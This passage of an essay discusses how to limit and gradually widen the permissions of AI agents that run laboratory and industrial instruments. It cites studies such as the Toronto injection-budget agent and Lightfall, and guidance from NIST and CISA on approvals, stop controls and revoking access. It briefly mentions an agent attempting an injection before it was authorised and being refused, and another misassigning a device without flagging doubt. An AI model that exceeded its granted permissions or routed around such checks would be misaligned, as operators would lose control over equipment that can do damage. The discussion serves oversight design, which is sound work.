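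The fall from 20% to 2.26% is convincing, since the first two mirrors were nearly identical and the correction removed a systematic error. The further improvement to 0.79% could be luck, because three earlier runs with identical timings and no agent differed from one another by 1.7%. The researchers planned to make a mirror from a human-written recipe for the current software but never did, so there is no direct comparison with human work.

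The agent produced these mirrors without sending any direct commands to devices, so the Recipe tier was enough for this job. Most of the help it received had little to do with its lack of Manual access. People loaded the glass, measured the mirrors and corrected the instructions, and a separate model session read the laboratory's archive. A Manual key might have let the agent free the vacuum valve that a researcher had to open by hand, but better instructions would have kept the valve from sticking.

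In both laboratories, the researchers chose tasks that suited the permissions. The live runs at the Korean air-handling plant, where agents reached their target in 12 of 14 cases with one adjustable setting each, have the same limitation. A fairer test would give one agent the same set of tasks under a short list of permitted commands and a long one. The coating machine's emulator would allow this without risk to the hardware, at least for tasks that don't depend on the quality of the film.

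### AILA's claim that its list rules out nothing

Mandal and colleagues claim that their restrictions on AILA do not reduce its capabilities. Because the permitted operations are meant to combine into any experiment, they conclude that withholding the others does not rule out new experiments.

This argument rests on how they drew up the list, and they did not test it. Their 100 benchmark tasks cannot settle the question because they wrote the tasks for AILA. The failures they recorded fall into four groups: faulty code, the wrong agent, the wrong tool, and actions that departed from the instructions. None of the groups covers tasks that needed a withheld operation, which could mean that the list is complete or only that the benchmark included no such task.

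The claim is plausible if an experiment begins after a technician has prepared the microscope, because choosing an area, setting the scan and moving the tip are enough for most imaging. It is harder to defend if preparation counts as part of the experiment, because the laser usually has to be realigned after somebody fits a new cantilever. An agent that is not allowed to align the laser would have to stop and wait for help in the middle of any study that uses several cantilevers.

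In one of Mandal and colleagues' demonstrations, AILA measured how friction on graphite changes as the tip presses harder, in six steps from 0.2 to 1.2 volts. The voltage is the detector's signal for the bending of the cantilever. Converting the load to newtons requires knowing how stiff the cantilever is and how the signal relates to its bending. Thermal calibration, a common way to measure the stiffness, is one of the operations withheld from AILA. AILA could use a stiffness value that a person had already measured this way, but could not obtain it alone.

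So the list probably rules out few experiments but prevents many workflows from running from start to finish without staff. A laboratory could measure this by counting how many of last year's experiments needed an excluded operation after the agent would have started. If the count is small and a person is usually nearby, the restriction takes away little capability. But if a laboratory wants to run for several days without staff, the same list may halt its work on the first night.

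### The costs that remain

Some faults clear only when a device restarts. A mild case is the experimental radio in *LLMind 2.0*, which could not leave a noisy channel without a reboot. The more often such faults occur outside working hours, the more a ban on restarts limits the agent. The coating machine never needed a restart, because the agent could clear the machine's repeated pauses by trying again. But in one run the agent's own software stopped because its login had expired, and a supervising session had to resume it. The recipe continued unharmed in the meantime. A developer who bars the agent from restarting equipment should also plan for restarting the agent itself.

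Restrictions can also make faults harder to diagnose, because finding a fault often means operating one part at a time. The coating machine's agent could use only its short test recipes for this, and the researchers never found out why the discharge failed to start in the first run. Direct commands might have helped, but the agent would still have been reading the same out-of-date values.

A wider list does not guarantee a good diagnosis either. The agent in Lightfall can use every panel, device and scan procedure that the user's login allows, yet Pandolfi and colleagues found that it could not reliably diagnose ambiguous faults or plan very unusual experiments. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models are more capable. As models improve, agents will be able to do more with low-level access, so excluding it will sacrifice more capability.

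The loss of new procedures is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can list them in advance. The ion trap's filter excludes experiments that change course mid-run in response to a measurement. Fixed tools also exclude some procedures. Wall and colleagues' microscope agent could invent a focusing method only because it had separate tools for changing the focus and taking an image.

Rules about the order of commands can also block sensible improvisation, and sometimes a warning is enough. When the agent built by Du, Luo and colleagues focuses an X-ray microscope, it is supposed to scan a line, adjust the lens and take an image, in that order. If it departs from this order, the software warns it but lets it continue. In one experiment, the first line scan showed no clear peak because the lens was badly out of focus, so the agent repeated the scan and triggered the warning. A strict rule would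 have blocked this reasonable decision. The agent went on to find a good focus after trying eight lens positions. A warning would be a poor way to stop a stage from hitting a detector, but it is suitable here because an extra scan does little harm and separate checks refuse motor positions outside the permitted range.

Approvals take more staff time as the agent's workload grows. At 5 minutes each, 20 approvals a day would take an hour and 40 minutes, which could easily cancel the time the agent saves. Interruptions also make people more likely to approve requests without reading them. Du, Luo and colleagues let the user require approval for each tool separately. By default, only the tools that run Python or shell commands need approval, so routine measurements can continue overnight.

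## Widening the list as evidence accumulates

An action list that suits an agent's first week may be too short for its second year. At first, nobody knows how often the agent will misread a sensor or pick the wrong motor. Months later, the logs hold hundreds of its decisions, and the facility can use them to revise the list. It therefore helps if the facility grants each permission for a purpose, changes it as results come in, and can take it back.

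### From reading to unattended work

Permissions usually widen in four stages, and each stage produces evidence for deciding on the next.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What a person does | What the facility can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read measurements, alarms and documents | Operates the machine | Whether the agent's diagnoses are right |
| Proposals | Write a complete command or plan | Checks it and starts it | How often people correct or reject it |
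| Pre-approved procedures | Start a tested procedure with values inside set bounds | Approves the procedure in advance, and perhaps each use | Whether the procedures finish as expected |
| Unattended action within a budget | Choose and run many actions up to a fixed total | Sets the limits and reviews the results | How well the agent chooses when nobody is watching |

A single agent can be at several stages at once. It might run routine scans unattended but still need a person to start anything that moves a detector.

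*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for the early stages at a detector at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The detector, called the Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT), signals that a collision has happened, and the larger ALICE experiment cannot record physics data without it. Operators watch it around the clock. When some channels start giving poor data, they must quickly work out whether the cause is a communication glitch, a wrong setting or broken hardware.

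In the pilot, the assistant would read selected measurements, alarm logs and approved documents, and suggest what to do. It would run on an isolated network with no internet connection, so the laboratory would have to host the language model itself.

Later, the assistant would gain a few "Quick Commands", buttons in the operators' existing control program. Each would run one approved procedure with bounded parameters, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards under known safe conditions. The assistant could only propose a command, giving its reason and a preview of the low-level operations. An operator with the right role would have to confirm it. Before the command ran, ordinary software would check the request against the state of the detector and block it if, for example, there was a conflicting alarm.

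The preview is a good idea, because an operator who sees only the words "Reset boards" has little to judge. Mermer and colleagues also want operators to mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They intend the marks to measure the assistant's accuracy, but a facility could also require a set number of correct marks for the same suggestion before adding it as a button. The proposal is useful as a design, but it has no results yet to show that the steps work.

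At the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, an agent already proposes operations for a person to approve. *Orchestrating agentic systems at ALS beamline 5.3.1 with Osprey and Bluesky* (Chan, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent turns a scientist's request into a sequence of predefined operations. The scientist can inspect, change or reject the plan on screen before it goes to the queue server. The agent gets physical constants from a reference database, such as the X-ray energies at which an element absorbs strongly, so the scientist has fewer numbers to check. Chan and colleagues write in one place that the system requires approval and in another that it can require it, so anyone who copies the design should check that the approval step is switched on.

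A facility can also let its software do more without expanding the language model's permissions. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for a neutron instrument at a NIST research reactor. Its chat interface cannot operate the instrument. A separate program runs the measurements and checks each point with an independent calculation. The program can read the instrument's limits but never changes them. In a live experiment, it took 40 measurements, choosing them as results came in, and they agreed with a conventional measurement of the same crystal. Any new procedure of this kind must be simulated and explicitly authorised before it runs on the real instrument.

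### A laboratory agent with an injection budget

The clearest example of the last stage is *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study that gave an agent limited control of an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. The task was to find which of six oxidants best turns a simple compound, p-toluidine, into a dye. People prepared 28 small wells by hand, with each oxidant at four strengths plus four controls. The agent injected samples from the wells into the instrument, interpreted the results and decided what to inject next.

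The researcher had four controls. A switch turned the agent's ability to act on or off. The researcher also approved each campaign, or series of measurements, once, and this approval covered its goal, method, injection volume, permitted wells and maximum number of injections. A stop button cancelled the agent's current turn of reasoning and tool calls, and an emergency stop overrode both the switch and the campaign approval.

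| Action | When the agent could do it |
|---|---|
| Read project records and instrument status, analyse data, fill in forms | At any time |
| Register a plate of samples or submit a single injection | While execution was switched on |
| Choose, submit and repeat injections in a campaign | After a person had approved the campaign and switched execution on |
| Approve a campaign, exceed its budget, use other wells, delete records or alter its own history | Never |

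The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes. In one case, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched execution on, was refused, and then posted the request in the project's shared chat for the researcher to consider. The others involved coordination problems, such as repeated calls, wells already in the queue and an instrument that another session was using. The agent never tried to use an unapproved method, so the campaign provides little evidence of how well the checks would stop an agent that tried to exceed a safety limit.

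Once the campaign was running, the agent needed little attention. It worked for almost eight and a half hours, its longest stretch without a message from the researcher, and in that time submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most dye, and the best well for each of the next three oxidants gave about 7% to 8% as much. A separate analysis in the manufacturer's software also ranked this condition first, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product. But each condition had only one well, so the chemistry still needs repeating.

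About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

Another 12 injections did not count towards the limit. The agent had submitted 11 of them individually before the campaign was approved, and the twelfth was a blank run during method development. A budget meant to protect a scarce sample or a delicate instrument should count every injection, however it is submitted.

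The researcher wanted every well measured, so the real campaign could not show whether the agent makes good choices when injections are scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent, based on Claude Opus 5, received the stored result for each well it picked. The agent never identified the best well with one or two injections, identified it in two campaigns out of three with four, and always identified it with eight or more. Eight wells chosen at random would include the best one 29% of the time.

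The number of injections allowed also seemed to change how the agent searched. It usually reached the best well at about the seventh injection, but in the one campaign with enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. A generous limit can therefore waste instrument time even when it causes no damage. These results come from one plate and one model, and random choice is an easy baseline to beat.

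The agent prepared no reactions, and its checks do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. Liu and colleagues want to extend the system to preparation, where a mistake could hurt someone. The agent's good record on measurements would be weak evidence that it could prepare reactions safely, because measuring a finished sample does not test whether the agent would mix the wrong chemicals.

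### Permission by role

In Lightfall, the control platform for X-ray instruments, the agent's tools depend on who is logged in, so only a staff member's agent can set devices or abort scans. Pandolfi and colleagues explain that staff can also switch sets of tools on or off for a session, so two research programmes that share an instrument can give the agent different lists of tools.

An agent running outside Lightfall, for example on a scientist's laptop, can get the same access. It sends its name and version, and the logged-in user approves or denies the connection. If the user approves, the agent receives the user's session tokens and can use them until the session ends.

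This is convenient, but the US standards institute NIST warns against a similar practice in *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity. When an agent uses a person's credentials, it can be hard to tell afterwards which of them took an action. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. The Toronto system is closer to this, since it logs both the project room's owner and the agent for every change to the records.

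A login also reflects the person's skills, which the agent may lack. A safer rule permits a function only if the user may use it, the facility has cleared this agent for it, and the current task needs it. The coating machine's software already applies a simple form of the second condition, with site-wide settings that can lower the tier of every agent's key.

### Who decides

The maker of a device knows which commands can damage it. The facility knows what the device is connected to and who shares it, and the operator knows what is happening today. It makes sense to let each of them shorten the list of allowed commands, but an operator should not be able to lengthen it beyond what the facility allows. The Toronto laboratory, for instance, keeps a list of approved measurement methods on the instrument's computer, and the researcher chooses from it for each campaign.

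Manufacturers increasingly build AI features into industrial devices, which could leave the owner with an agent nobody on site chose. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, advise buyers to specify in the contract what these features do and when the operator can turn them off. They also want the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action.

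The agent can influence the decision but should not make it. In the Toronto system, the agent drafts the campaign limits from the researcher's request, and the researcher approves them. This saves time, but people are more likely to overlook an overly generous limit in a draft than to write one themselves. Facility-wide ceilings, set before any campaign begins, would reduce the harm from a careless approval.

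### How much evidence is enough

An accident-free record only puts an upper limit on a command's likely accident rate. Suppose an agent has used a command *n* times without an accident, and each use has the same independent chance *p* of causing one. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 300 accident-free uses, we can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1%.

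In the restart example, which uses invented figures, the agent restarted a device three times a week with a 0.2% weekly chance of an accident, or about 0.07% per restart. Confirming that the risk is no higher would take about 4,500 restarts without an accident, or 29 years at three a week. A laboratory with one machine will never collect that much evidence about rare accidents.

A team can learn faster from frequent events, such as proposals that operators reject, calls that the software refuses, and near misses. It can also run thousands of trials in an emulator, as long as the emulator does not share the real machine's mistakes. The coating machine's emulator had the same swapped valve labels as the machine itself.

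The calculation also assumes that nothing changes. When something does, part of the old evidence no longer applies, and the facility should review the list. These responses are reasonable starting points:

| Event | What may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model or rewritten instructions | The record of good behaviour | Go back to proposals and repeat the emulator tests |
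| New firmware or a replaced part | Units, default values and limits | Suspend the affected commands until someone has checked them |
| A near miss | The belief that the checks cover this kind of error | Withdraw the command until staff find the cause |
| A sudden rise in refused calls | The agent's understanding of the task, or the fit of the list | Read the log before changing either |
| A permission unused for months | The need for it | Remove it |

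A new model is the easiest of these changes to miss, because a supplier may replace the old one without anyone touching the equipment. The Toronto simulator runs the agent through the same submission checks as the real instrument, so a laboratory could use it to compare the two models before allowing the new one to inject anything.

Permissions also outlast their purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes agents that stay in place after a pilot project ends, with the access they had at the start. An expiry date prevents this without anyone having to remember to revoke access. Approval for a campaign ends with the campaign, but the ion trap's reusable tokens last until somebody revokes them.

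Withdrawal also has to work while the machine is running. In the Toronto system, switching off execution takes effect before the agent's next action that changes something. The emergency stop also refuses new submissions and keeps the agent from waking when results arrive, but an injection already under way continues. The instrument's queue can hold 20 runs, which would take five hours at the 15 minutes per run assumed in the simulations, so a laboratory should check whether a stop also clears the queue. Liu and colleagues used neither the stop button nor the emergency stop during the physical campaign, and it is better to test both before they are needed.

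### What official guidance recommends

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published principles for AI in industrial control. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions.

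Much of the advice is about introducing such a system and withdrawing it. Owners should first test it outside production, starting with simple tests and moving to realistic ones with hardware attached. Once it is running, they should audit it regularly and log its actions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. They should also set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

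The same document divides an industrial plant into levels, from sensors and controllers at the bottom to business networks at the top. According to it, companies typically use predictive models at the operational levels, for example to detect early signs of machine failure and alert an operator. They typically use language models at the business level, sometimes on data exported from the plant. By that account, an agent that changes settings on running equipment, as at the Korean air-handling plant, was well ahead of ordinary industrial practice at the end of 2025.

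NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten tenets for agents in general. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for human involvement when the stakes rise. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

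The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech reports that government agencies recommend starting agents on low-risk tasks and adding autonomy only as security controls mature. This supports widening the list in stages, but each facility has to decide which tasks are low-risk and when its controls are mature.

### Approvals and unattended operation

CISA and its partners want a person involved when AI controls equipment, but NIST warns that relying too heavily on approvals leads to "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Mandal and colleagues left approvals out of AILA, the microscope agent, because waiting for a person would slow it down.

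The case for keeping a person involved is that people catch errors no rule covers. When Lightfall's agent assigned a motion to the wrong device without flagging any doubt, a scientist noticed. The software raised no error because both devices were real and the new panel worked. If the agent had been running unattended overnight, the mistake would have lasted at least until morning.

Once approvals become routine, though, they still delay the work but provide much less protection. Operators may also lose the skill to run the equipment by hand, a risk that CISA and ASD's ACSC raise. That would make it harder to withdraw the agent's permissions, because somebody has to take over its work.

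Approving a whole campaign is a sensible compromise, and NIST mentions a similar remedy, approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions. In Toronto, one decision covered 20 injections, so the researcher had time to read it properly. But a mistake in that one approval affects everything that follows. This is acceptable when the worst likely result is a wasted sample or a lost night of instrument time. A separate approval each time is worth the delay for a restart on shared equipment, or anything else that could do lasting damage. These requests should be rare enough that people still read them.

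A facility can test whether its approvals still work by occasionally inserting a request that the operator should refuse, with the command disconnected from the hardware. In the restart example, approval was worthwhile only if it prevented at least five accidents in eight. If operators catch fewer than five in eight of the planted requests, asking them more often will probably make things worse, and the facility should either cut the number of requests or take the command off the list.
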